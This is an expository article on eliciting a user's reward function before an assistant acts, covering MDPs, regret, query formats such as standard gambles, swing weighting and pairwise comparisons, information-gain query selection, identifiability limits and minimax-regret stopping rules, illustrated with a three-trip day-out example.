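# Asking for a reward function before acting: what it costs and how it fails

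## What does it mean to ask for a reward function before acting?

Asking for a reward function before acting is one way for an assistant to help a user whose wishes it does not yet know. The assistant first asks the user questions. From the answers it works out a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each step of a task, so that a higher total means a better outcome for that user. It then does the task alone, aiming for the highest total it can find. Decision analysts have long interviewed clients in much this way, and AI researchers use the same idea for robots and planning software.

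The scheme suits tasks where the assistant knows a lot about what is possible but nothing about what the user wants. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, give the example of an architect. Architects already know how to design houses, but each house is for different clients, so the problem is new every time. The goal is also usually tacit, meaning that the person who has it cannot describe it accurately on request.

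*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a higher-stakes case from medicine. In its model of prenatal testing, two tests can detect a chromosomal abnormality, and both raise the risk of miscarriage. The riskier test is more accurate and can be done earlier in the pregnancy. Doctors can learn the probabilities from experts or from data. But the best choice also depended heavily on how the patient felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, which doctors can't look up in a database for a new patient. Clinicians had often assumed that all patients had the same preferences, which led to the advice that all women over 35 should take a test. Chajewska and colleagues concluded that such advice rarely suits all of them.

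### The task in symbols

Most of the work on this subject describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP is a list of five things, ⟨S, A, T, r, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states the task can be in, and A is the set of available actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.
- r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

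In one of De Peuter and Kaski's test problems, for example, a user plans a day out from a list of 100 sights. A state is the set of sights on the itinerary, and an action adds or removes one sight. If the trip runs over twelve hours, only removals are possible. The reward for a step is the change in the trip's score, which weighs the user's enjoyment against the admission charges, so the rewards add up to the score of the finished trip. These transitions involve no chance, unlike those in their other problem, where the user runs something like a bakery and must decide how much to make before knowing how much customers will buy.

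A policy is a rule for choosing actions, written π(s) = a. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state onward:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

The sum is over all the states s′ that might come next. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that step leads to.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, list confusion between reward and value among the reasons people find rewards hard to specify. Suppose a full itinerary includes a long museum visit worth 3 points. Removing the museum has a reward of −3, but if this frees enough time to add two gardens worth 2.5 points each, the three steps together earn +2. A user who calls the removal a good move is right about its value, but an assistant that records this answer as a positive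 reward is wrong, because the reward is still −3.

The last definition is regret, the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one for the true reward function:

Regret(π, r) = max V(π′, r) − V(π, r)

Here V(π, r) is the value of policy π from the start of the task under reward function r, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Regret is the natural way to evaluate asking first because it measures what the user loses in the task itself, which can be zero even with a wrong reward function.

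### Elicit, then automate

In the first phase, the assistant elicits the reward function. De Peuter and Kaski assume, in line with earlier work, that the assistant already knows every other part of the MDP and has a reward class, the set of reward functions it considers possible. Often these functions are weighted sums. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for instance, a robot has a list of measurable features of each state, and the reward is the sum of each feature times its weight. Only the human knows the weights, so eliciting the reward function means finding them.

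Somebody must choose the features first, and Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, bring that step into the procedure as well. Their method takes people without technical training from a task described in ordinary language to its fundamental objectives, then to measurable outcomes that capture those objectives. It selects some of the outcomes as terms of the reward function and fits the weights by asking which results the person prefers. (Comparisons like these are only one kind of query.)

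In the second, automated phase, the assistant computes a policy from what it has learned and acts in place of the user. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the same split for robots that learn from demonstrations, with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the robot works without supervision. The robot gets no more evidence about the reward once deployment starts, so it can only average over its remaining uncertainty.

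In their office-supplies example, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose the learning phase has left the robot thinking that θ is either 0.2 or 0.9, with equal odds. The robot averages these to 0.55, at which 90 paperclips score 49.5, 90 staples score 40.5 and the mixed batch scores 50, so it makes the mixed batch. But the mixed batch isn't the best choice for either value of θ. If the robot had known θ, it would have made staples at 0.2 and scored 72, or paperclips at 0.9 and scored 81.

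The asking phase ends when the assistant first acts, and the assistant may do plenty of planning before then. Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, observe that researchers often treat elicitation as a preliminary to the search for the best choice. They prefer to interleave the two, so that the search determines which preferences are worth asking about. Chajewska and colleagues' program similarly computes the best strategy so far, asks the most useful next question, and stops asking when the expected loss from stopping is small enough. Both methods still count as asking first here, because the questions end before anyone carries out the plan.

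Two other approaches are closely related. Inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), infers a reward function from observed behaviour, which it assumes to be optimal, instead of asking questions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this method for tasks like driving, where the trade-offs are hard to write down. An assistant that gives advice, such as the one De Peuter and Kaski propose, leaves the actions to the user and learns about the reward function from the user's responses.

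### Why researchers start from this scheme

Planning methods take a complete MDP as input and return a policy. If only the reward function r is missing, the obvious step is to get it from the only party who has it and leave everything else unchanged. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* makes this case by quoting Ng and Russell, who call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Once the right reward function is known, standard methods can solve the remaining problem.

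A system that learns by trial and error still needs to ask for the reward function. It can learn the transition probabilities by acting and seeing what happens, but it usually cannot see how much the user liked the result. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction". They add that transition probabilities tend to be stable within a field of application, while reward functions vary from one user to the next, so the system has to ask each new user.

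Watching is not much help either when the task is new to the user, because there is no record to learn from, although an assistant could watch the first few steps and then take over. Asking needs no record. It also puts a known limit on the user's work, since the user is free after the last question. De Peuter and Kaski therefore use it as one of the baselines for their advising assistant. The baseline asks the user for a fixed number of comparisons between day trips at the start, then makes every planning decision itself.

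### Three day trips

A much smaller version of the day-trip problem shows how errors in a reward function turn into losses. The user can choose from three trips. Trip A has an interest score of 8 and costs 60 euros, trip B scores 5 and costs 10 euros, and trip C scores 7 and costs 30 euros. The reward for a trip is its interest score minus k times its price. The user's true k is 0.05, so 20 euros weigh as much as one point of interest. The assistant knows everything except k, asks for it, and books the trip with the highest reward. Because there is only one decision, reward and value are the same, and regret is the difference between two rewards.

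| Trip | Interest | Price | Reward at k = 0.02 | at k = 0.05 (true) | at k = 0.09 | at k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 60 | **6.8** | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | **3.8** |
| C | 7 | 30 | 6.4 | **5.5** | **4.3** | 3.4 |

The best trip for this user is C, worth 5.5. If the user reports 0.02, the assistant books A, which is worth 5.0 to the user, for a loss of 0.5. If the user reports 0.12, the assistant books B, worth 4.5, for a loss of 1. Reporting 0.09 causes no loss, because C still ranks first.

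An error in the reported k does harm only if it changes which trip is best. A and C tie when k is 1/30, or about 0.033, and B and C tie when k is 0.1, so the assistant books C for any value in between. The report of 0.09 is therefore harmless, even though its error of 0.04 is larger than the 0.03 error in the harmful report of 0.02.

Chajewska and colleagues generalize this geometry. If a single number in the user's preferences is uncertain, each strategy's expected score is a straight line in that number, and the best strategy changes only where two lines cross. They prove, starting from the case where the user's scores for different outcomes are statistically independent, that the most informative yes-or-no question about the number splits its range at such a crossing. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, concludes that an optimal decision usually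 needs less than full knowledge of the user's preferences. For example, how much the user would have liked an outcome is irrelevant if that outcome cannot occur in the current situation.

Whether an error in k is harmless depends on the options available, so 0.09 is not a good enough answer in itself. Suppose trip C sells out after the interview. The true k now favours A over B, 5.0 to 4.5, and the two trips tie at k = 0.06. The assistant that recorded 0.09 books B and loses half a point, while the one that recorded 0.02 books A and loses nothing. This reverses the earlier result, though neither the user nor what the user said has changed. It also qualifies Ng and Russell's remark about transferability, because an accurate reward function carries over to a new set of options, but one that merely picked the right option last time may not.

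### Effort and misleading answers

Answering questions takes work, and the answers may be misleading. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the other.

Regan and Boutilier note that people find it very hard to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences. A full reward function can require such a number for every action in every state. Chajewska and colleagues point to fatigue, and doubt that many people would use a tool that needs an interview of several hours. Answering can also be hard for software. In one of Regan and Boutilier's test cases, the users are application servers, which have to run heavy simulations to work out what a given amount of computing resource is worth to them. In the day-trip example, most of this effort would be wasted. The assistant doesn't need k if it learns that the user would pay 20 euros more to get two more points with C than with B, but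 would not pay another 30 euros to get one more point with A.

Those are also fairly easy questions for this user. Chajewska and colleagues report that people are most likely to answer wrongly near their point of indifference. This user's is 20 euros a point, and the two questions concern 10 and 30 euros a point. A user with a true k of 0.098 would find it much harder to choose between B and C, but the wrong choice would be worse by only about 0.04 because the two trips are nearly equal for that user.

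Answers that are all biased in the same direction are a more serious problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that people are prone to misstating their objectives, and Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that different elicitation methods give very different results for the same person. Suppose the day-tripper answers every question as though a point of interest were worth about 8 euros, when on the day it will be worth 20. The answers consistently fit a k of 0.12, so more questions of the same kind would make the assistant more confident in that figure without bringing it any closer to the correct value of 0.05.

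## What kinds of question can reveal a reward function?

In the day-trip example, the assistant was missing one number, k, the weight on price. It could ask for k directly. It could also ask the user to choose between two trips, or between a trip and a gamble, and calculate k from the choice. These questions differ in how hard they are to answer and in what the assistant has to assume to get k from the answer.

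### Ratings, gambles and bounds

The simplest format is a direct rating, such as "How good would this be, from 0 to 100?" The assistant can record the answer as given, but it must first define the ends of the scale, since a 70 means little until the user knows what 0 and 100 stand for. In the British government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), the best option under consideration gets 100, the worst gets 0, and experts place the others in between. In an MDP, the same question is "What is r(s, a)?" The user has to judge how much better one result is than another, and do so consistently, so that the step from 20 to 30 is worth as much as the step from 70 to 80.

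The standard gamble gives those steps a definite meaning. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, the person chooses as though maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. For a finished task, that number is the total reward. The user considers the question "Would you rather have x for certain, or a lottery that gives you the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise?" and adjusts p until the two options seem equally good. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the lottery has expected utility p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0, so u(x) = p.

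With the true k of 0.05, the three trips were worth 5.0 (A), 4.5 (B) and 5.5 (C). The assistant can ask the user to compare trip A for certain with a lottery that gives C with probability p and B otherwise. This user is indifferent at p = (5.0 − 4.5) / (5.5 − 4.5) = 0.5. The assistant knows everything about the trips except k, so it can solve for k from that answer, and only 0.05 fits. If the user had said 0.4 or 0.6, the assistant would have arrived at about 0.052 or 0.047 and still booked C. However, the user has to imagine a lottery over holidays and treat its probabilities as real, and the assistant has to know in advance which trips are the best and worst for this user.

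In a bound query, the assistant asks the user only whether r(s, a) is at least b. Regan and Boutilier note that the assistant can put this as a standard gamble with p already filled in. A question at the midpoint of the possible range halves it, so if a reward lies between 0 and 10, five answers narrow it to an interval about 0.3 wide. If the user isn't sure, Regan and Boutilier suggest assuming that the reward is within a small margin of b.

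### Asking for weights

When the reward function is a weighted sum, the assistant can ask about the weights. "How important is price to you?" is a poor question, because the right weight depends on how much the options differ in price. The British guide gives the example of choosing a family car: safety matters a great deal to most buyers, but it should have little weight if every car on the list is about equally safe.

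Swing weighting builds the range into the question. *Setting population-size targets for geese causing socio-economic conflicts* presents it as a thought experiment. The participant imagines an option with the worst result on every objective, then picks the one objective they would most like to swing from its worst result to its best. That swing gets 100 points, and the participant rates the other swings against it. Each weight is the swing's share of all the points:

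wᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + … + pₙ)

For the day trips, the worst imaginable option has an interest score of 5 and costs 60 euros. Raising the interest to 8 is worth 3 points to this user, and cutting the price to 10 euros is worth 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. The user should therefore give the interest swing 100 points and the price swing 83. The assistant can then calculate k as 0.83 × 3/50, or 0.05. If all the trips had cost between 28 and 32 euros, the user should have given the price swing about 7 points. An assistant that asked how important price is in general, and was told "nearly as important as interest", could not tell which of these cases applied.

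### What a weighted sum assumes

Weighted sums save an enormous number of questions. Suppose a trip has ten attributes with five levels each. That makes nearly ten million possible trips, and without further structure the user would have to value every one. An additive utility function has the form

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here vᵢ rates the levels of one attribute from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the scaling constant λᵢ sets how much that attribute counts. Each of the ten attributes has three middle levels to value, and the ten scaling constants must add up to 1, which leaves 39 unknowns. Most of the questions can also be local, concerning one attribute while everything else stays the same. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, consider this a major practical advantage because people struggle to keep more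 than five or six attributes in mind. Only the scaling constants require questions about complete outcomes.

The additive form is valid only if the user is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each level of each attribute the same probability. For example, a trip might involve a choice of place (park or museum) and of lunch (picnic or restaurant). One lottery gives even odds of a picnic in the park or a restaurant lunch at the museum. Another gives even odds of a picnic at the museum or a restaurant lunch in the park. Each place and each lunch has a probability of one half in both lotteries, so a user with additive preferences wouldn't care which lottery they got. Someone who enjoys picnics only in parks would care, and no choice of weights in the additive form can represent their preferences.

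Braziunas and Boutilier use a looser model, generalized additive independence, which adds up the utilities of groups of attributes. Place and lunch would go into one group. If the ten attributes fall into five separate pairs, the number of unknowns rises from 39 to 119. Groups can also overlap. Utility can then be shifted between groups through a shared attribute without changing the total, so the utility of a single group has no fixed meaning. To solve this, Braziunas and Boutilier hold the neighbouring attributes at agreed reference levels while the user answers. In a local comparison, the user says whether they would prefer one partial outcome to another, given those levels. The assistant still needs the utility of two complete outcomes per group to put the groups on a common scale.

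Factoring works the same way for an MDP. In Regan and Boutilier's application-server case, the assistant divides three units of computing resource between two servers. The problem has 90 states and 10 actions, so it has 900 rewards. Each reward is the sum of the two servers' utilities minus the cost of moving resources. A server's utility depends only on its own resource level (four possibilities) and its own demand (three), so all 900 rewards can be calculated from 24 utilities and the moving costs.

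### Comparisons

"Which of these two do you prefer?" is the most common query in recent work on robots. In Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, the user watches two trajectories, which are complete runs of states and actions, and picks one. The reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features, ω · Φ(ξ). If the user answers without error, choosing ξ₁ over ξ₂ means that

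ω · (Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)) > 0

which rules out part of the range of possible weights. For the day trips, a preference for C over B means that 7 − 30k is greater than 5 − 10k, so k is below 0.1.

Comparisons can also help with the confusion between reward and value. Regan and Boutilier point out that comparing whole policies keeps the two apart, but a whole policy is hard for a person to take in. A trajectory is more concrete but may be full of irrelevant detail, so they suggest showing counts of the events that matter instead. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, ask people to compare two actions at the current moment, for example whether a car should slow down or change lanes. Their model treats the answer as a judgement of long-term value. An assistant using this model would therefore correctly interpret a user who says "remove the museum" because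 this makes room for two gardens.

A choice between two options yields at most one bit of information, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes, so learning a reward function from such choices can take many of them. Researchers have tried to get more information from each question by asking how much better the preferred option is. In a user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people found this graded format slightly harder than a choice with an "About Equal" option, and the reward functions learned from the two formats did not differ significantly in quality.

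The format of a question can also change the weights inferred from the answers. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium two tasks. In one, patients chose between pairs of treatments twelve times. In the other, swing weighting, they assigned points to improvements in each treatment attribute. Most patients found both tasks easy, although the researchers had expected swing weighting to be easier. Five-year survival ranked first under both methods, but it received 59 to 63 percent of the total weight in the choice task and only 31 to 33 percent in swing weighting. The researchers suspect that free rating encourages people to spread their points too evenly. An assistant that used only one format would not have detected this difference in weights.

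### Questions in words

All of these formats assume that the assistant already has the right list of features. If the day-tripper hates queues, no rating or comparison of interest scores and prices will reveal that, because queues aren't in the model. An open-ended question such as "What would spoil the day for you?" might. Open questions can also show that the assistant was wrong to treat two criteria as independent. The British guide warns that people asked for a score sometimes answer "it depends on" another criterion, and treats this as a sign that the two are linked.

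Open questions are natural to answer, but the answers are hard to use. A yes to a bound query has one mathematical meaning, while "I'd rather not rush" could refer to the number of sights, the walking speed or the time of the last train. Somebody has to translate the sentence into a feature or a constraint, and the size of its weight usually remains unknown. It makes sense to start with open questions and follow them with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues did something similar in their user study, where participants first ranked features described in plain language and then compared trajectories.

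### From an answer to a probability

People sometimes choose the option they like less, so treating each answer as a strict inequality is risky. One slip could rule out the true reward function for good. Most systems use a choice model instead, usually the softmax:

P(user picks C over B) = exp(β·R(C)) / (exp(β·R(C)) + exp(β·R(B)))

The probability that the user picks a given option depends only on β times the difference between the two rewards. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and when β is large the user almost always picks the better option. Mistakes are most likely when the two rewards are nearly equal, as with real users.

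Suppose the assistant considers two reward functions for the day trips, k = 0.05 and k = 0.12, equally likely. It asks, "C or B?" and assumes that β is 1. If k is 0.05, C is better by 1.0, and the user picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If k is 0.12, C is worse by 0.4, and the probability is 0.40. The user picks C. By Bayes' rule the assistant multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the answer and rescales:

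P(k = 0.05 | C) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.65

One answer has raised the assistant's confidence from 50 to 65 percent. With β = 5, the same answer would have raised it to 89 percent, so the result depends heavily on how reliable the assistant assumes the user is. Each further answer multiplies the odds in the same way, so a second, independent choice of C over B would raise the 65 percent to 77. This calculation assumes that the user's errors are independent, which is false if a bias affects every answer.

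Bıyık and colleagues extend the model to users who can't tell the options apart. They add a smallest noticeable difference, δ, and an "About Equal" answer:

P(user picks C) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(C)))

With δ = 1 and a true difference of 1.0 in favour of C, the user picks C half the time, B 12 percent of the time and "About Equal" 38 percent of the time. Offering "About Equal" consistently reduced the number of wrong answers in the paper's simulations.

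### Choosing the next question

Information gain is a way to rank possible queries before asking any of them. It measures how much the assistant expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward function, in bits. Bıyık and colleagues write it as a difference between two entropies, where entropy H is a measure of unpredictability:

information gain = H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer | ω)

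The first term is high when the assistant can't predict the answer. The second is high when the user might answer either way even if the assistant knew their weights. A good query therefore has an answer that the assistant can't predict but the user can give confidently.

For the two candidate values of k, with equal odds and β = 1, the three possible comparisons come out as follows.

| Question | P(first trip) if k = 0.05 | P(first trip) if k = 0.12 | Information gain |
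|---|---|---|---|
| C or B? | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.08 bits |
| C or A? | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.11 bits |
| A or B? | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.30 bits |

The best question is "A or B?", because a user with k = 0.12 would almost never pick the expensive trip.

An older method, volume removal, tries to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible with each question but ignores how hard the question is to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate. The preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, so the robot splits the range in half and asks whether the user would like 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. They also prove that a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score under volume removal, even though its information gain is zero because every candidate predicts that the user is equally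 likely to choose either one.

Fifteen people tried both methods in two simulations, and 12 tried them with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the simulations, participants also saw the resulting behaviour, and they preferred the behaviour based on the information-gain answers. Later work such as *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the same criterion.

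Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general, so these systems pick one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible questions is finite, picking them this way yields at least 95 percent of the information in the best series if the system asks about three times as many questions.

But an answer can teach the assistant something about k without helping the user. In the example, C is the better booking on average before any question. If the assistant asks "C or B?" and the user says B, the probability of k = 0.05 falls to 0.31, but C is still slightly ahead. The assistant books C whichever answer it gets, so the 0.08 bits it learns don't benefit the user. Myers and colleagues therefore rank queries by the expected improvement in the value of the assistant's next action, and Regan and Boutilier rank them by the regret that an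 answer could remove.

### What no answer can settle

Even unlimited honest answers cannot determine some features of a reward function, the best known being scale and shift. If u predicts a user's choices among lotteries, then 10u + 3 predicts the same choices, so the 0 and 1 in the standard gamble are only a convention. In a sequential task, the shift has to apply to the total reward, because adding one point to every step would favour longer plans unless all plans have the same number of steps.

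A less obvious case is potential shaping. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for finished states, and change the rewards to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the reward may also depend on the next state, s′. In the earlier itinerary, removing the museum had a reward of −3 and each of the two gardens added 2.5, for a total of +2. Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is 0 at the start, 4 once the museum is gone, 2 after the first garden and 0 at the end. The three rewards become +1, +0.5 and +0.5, and the total is still +2 because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this holds for any transition probabilities and any starting states. Recording a positive reward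 for removing the museum is therefore a mistake only if the rewards for the gardens aren't lowered to match.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains unknown about a reward function even with infinite data of each kind. Comparisons of complete trajectories cannot detect shaping if the potential is the same in every starting state. Comparisons of fragments can, because a fragment can be a single step. But to answer a question about a single step, the user would have to judge the removal of the museum while ignoring the gardens.

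They also found that noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. A user who never errs reveals only the order of the options. If the user errs as the softmax predicts, the frequency of the errors also shows how far apart their rewards are. This works only if the softmax is exactly right and β is known, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same answers. When outcomes involve chance, the order alone isn't enough. If someone ranks C above A and A above B, the ranking doesn't show whether they would take A for certain or an even chance of C or B, but a standard gamble would.

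For a fixed task, most of this ambiguity is harmless because the reward functions that are still possible have the same optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues find that this holds for most kinds of data, but not for error-free comparisons.

A change in the task can make the ambiguity matter. Shaping is safe when only the transition probabilities change, but other ambiguities are not. Suppose a coastal walk is worth 4 points in sun and 0 in rain, each equally likely, and a museum is always worth 1.5. The walk averages 2 points, so the user prefers it. A reward function with the weather reversed, 0 for sun and 4 for rain, also averages 2 and fits that preference equally well. If the chance of sun drops to 10 percent in autumn, the walk is really worth 0.4 and the user should go to the museum, but the reversed function values the walk at 3.6 and still ranks it above the museum.

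Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data depend only on the long-term value of actions, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Their result applies when the reward depends on how a step turns out. Writing the reward as r(s, a) removes the ambiguity, but then the 2 points for the walk depend on the summer weather. "Walk or museum?" is a question about actions, and no number of answers to it will show how the user values a walk in the sun compared with one in the rain. Asking the user to compare the two finished walks would show this immediately.

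## How few questions are enough to act well?

Estimating every number in a reward function takes many questions. An MDP with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 rewards. Four bound queries, each halving a reward's possible range, narrow that range to a sixteenth of its original width. All 50 rewards therefore take 200 yes-or-no answers, and halving every range once more would take another 50.

Choosing the best policy usually takes fewer questions than identifying the reward function. In the day-trip example, the assistant only needs to know where k, the weight on price, lies relative to the thresholds of 1/30 and 1/10. It can ask "C or B?" first and book B if the user picks B. Otherwise it asks "C or A?" and books whichever trip the user picks. This user, whose k is 0.05, picks C both times, so the assistant books C without learning the exact value of k. One question with two possible answers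 can't always settle the choice, because there are three trips.

Sometimes the assistant needn't ask anything. Suppose it already knows that k is between 0.02 and 0.12. It can work out how much the user could lose from each booking:

| Trip | Regret at k = 0.02 | Regret at k = 0.12 | Maximum regret | Lowest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
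| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 3.4 |

The rewards are linear in k, so a trip's regret is greatest at one end of the range, and the larger of its two regrets in the table is a bound for every value in between. Booking C loses the user at most 0.4 points. If that loss is acceptable, the assistant can book C without asking any questions.

### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier apply the same reasoning to MDPs. They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies, f(s, a), which measure how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is then the sum of f(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, or r · f for short. If 𝓡 is the reward class that remains after the answers so far, three formulas define the method:

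- Regret: R(f, r) = max over g of (r · g − r · f)
- Maximum regret: MR(f, 𝓡) = max over r in 𝓡 of R(f, r)
- Minimax regret: MMR(𝓡) = min over f of MR(f, 𝓡)

Here g is any other policy. The formulas describe a game between the assistant and an imaginary adversary. The assistant picks a policy f, then the adversary picks the reward function r and the policy g that make the user's loss as large as possible. The assistant does best with the policy that minimizes this worst-case loss. If the minimum is δ, no policy can beat the assistant's by more than δ, whichever reward function in the class is the true one, so the assistant can stop asking once δ is small enough.

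Earlier work on planning with uncertain models mostly used a different criterion, maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value. For the day trips, maximin picks B because B's reward can't fall below 3.8. But a user with a k of 0.02 would get two points less from B than from their best trip, and this user would get one point less. Maximin leads to cautious choices like this because it ignores what else the user could have had under the same reward function.

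Minimax regret is harder to compute. The usual planning methods work through a task one step at a time, which would let the adversary choose new rewards at every step. Regan and Boutilier instead find the best policy against a list of the adversary's moves, add the adversary's most damaging reply to that policy to the list, and repeat. When no reply does more damage than those already listed, the policy is minimax optimal. The list usually stays short, but finding each reply is slow because the calculation needs a separate on-off variable for every combination of state and action.

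### Which reward to ask about

The minimax calculation also shows which questions could matter. Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing the next bound query. Both rules use the gap Δ(s, a), the difference between the highest and lowest values r(s, a) could still have, and set the bound at the midpoint of that range.

- "Halve largest gap" picks the state and action with the largest Δ(s, a).
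- "Current solution" picks the state and action with the largest value of f(s, a) · Δ(s, a) or g(s, a) · Δ(s, a), where f is the assistant's current policy and g is the adversary's.

Suppose one reward has a gap of 8, but neither policy collects it. A second reward has a gap of 2, and the assistant's policy has a visitation frequency of 5 there. Under "Halve largest gap", the assistant asks about the first reward. Under "Current solution", the first reward scores 0 and the second scores 10, so the assistant asks about the second, which is the one that affects the result.

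In the day-trip example, halving the range of k can be a waste of effort. If k is between 0.02 and 0.12, the midpoint is 0.07. Whichever side of 0.07 the user's k is on, C is still the safest single booking and could still lose the user 0.4 points. The assistant has halved its uncertainty about k without reducing the worst-case loss. Asking "C or B?" instead splits the range at a threshold, and the answer B would reduce the worst-case loss to zero.

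### Tests with simulated users

Regan and Boutilier tested the query rules on 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions. They drew a true reward function for each problem, gave the program only random bounds on every reward, and used the true function to answer its queries. They tried each rule with both minimax regret and maximin policies.

Minimax regret with the "current solution" rule did best. On average it took fewer than 100 queries to bring minimax regret to zero, which proved that the program's policy was optimal. The policy was already near-optimal after fewer than 50 queries, or less than one per reward, and the program needed the remaining queries to prove it.

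The "current solution" program did this with most of the reward function still unknown. By the end, it had shrunk the combined width of the reward ranges only to 67.8 percent of the original, while "halve largest gap" had shrunk it to 15.6 percent. The 20 problems had 1,000 combinations of state and action in total. "Current solution" asked no questions about most of them and up to eight about a few that had a large effect on the policy.

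In the server-allocation task, which has 900 combinations of state and action, regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries. The queries covered an average of 106.5 combinations, or 12 percent. The maximin program with the same query rule covered 68 percent.

The 12 percent figure makes the saving look larger than it is, because all 900 rewards follow from 24 server utilities and the moving costs. Halving the range of each utility four times would take only 96 questions, though this wouldn't guarantee a good policy. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier develop query rules that use this structure.

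The simulated users also never made a mistake. With this method, one wrong answer may lead the program to "prove" that the wrong policy is optimal. Contradictory answers can rule out every reward function in the class, as *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) points out for a similar regret-based method.

Computing time is another limit, because exact minimax regret was practical to calculate only for small MDPs. Allowing the on-off variables to take fractional values made the calculation much faster, with an average error well under 10 percent, and in the server task each calculation took less than three seconds. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, speed up the calculation by storing policies that are each best for some possible reward function. There are usually too many to store them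 all, so their program adds and removes policies as the answers come in.

### Weighing a question against its cost

Minimax regret guards against every reward function in the class, however unlikely. Chajewska and colleagues start instead from a probability distribution over utility functions, which they estimate from the recorded preferences of earlier patients. The assistant can then work with average losses, and it can rank questions by their value of information:

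value of information = Σ P(answer) · (best expected value after that answer) − best expected value now

The sum is over the possible answers. After each answer, the program checks whether it can stop by calculating the expected loss of its current recommendation π:

expected loss = average over u of [V(π_u, u) − V(π, u)]

Here u is a utility function that fits the answers so far, and π_u is the best strategy for it. The program draws many such functions at random, finds the best strategy for each, and averages the losses. It stops when the average falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

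In the day-trip example, suppose k is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.12. Booking C earns 4.45 points on average. An assistant that knew k would average 4.65, so the expected loss from booking C now is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.25, the assistant books C without asking, but with a threshold of 0.1, it keeps asking.

Chajewska and colleagues tested their program on the prenatal-testing problem, using utility functions from 51 pregnant women. They estimated the distribution from four fifths of the women at a time and tested it on the rest. The model has 108 possible outcomes, but with a loose threshold the program needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on the standard gamble's scale from 0 to 1. With a strict threshold, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015.

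These numbers are much smaller than Regan and Boutilier's, and most of the difference probably comes from the distribution. A program that starts with data on what other patients wanted needs to ask fewer questions. But it could also stop too early with a patient who is unlike the people in the database. The rule limits the average loss, and the largest loss for any one woman under the loose threshold was 0.28. A program using minimax regret would not stop while such a loss was still possible, unless the user had agreed to accept it.

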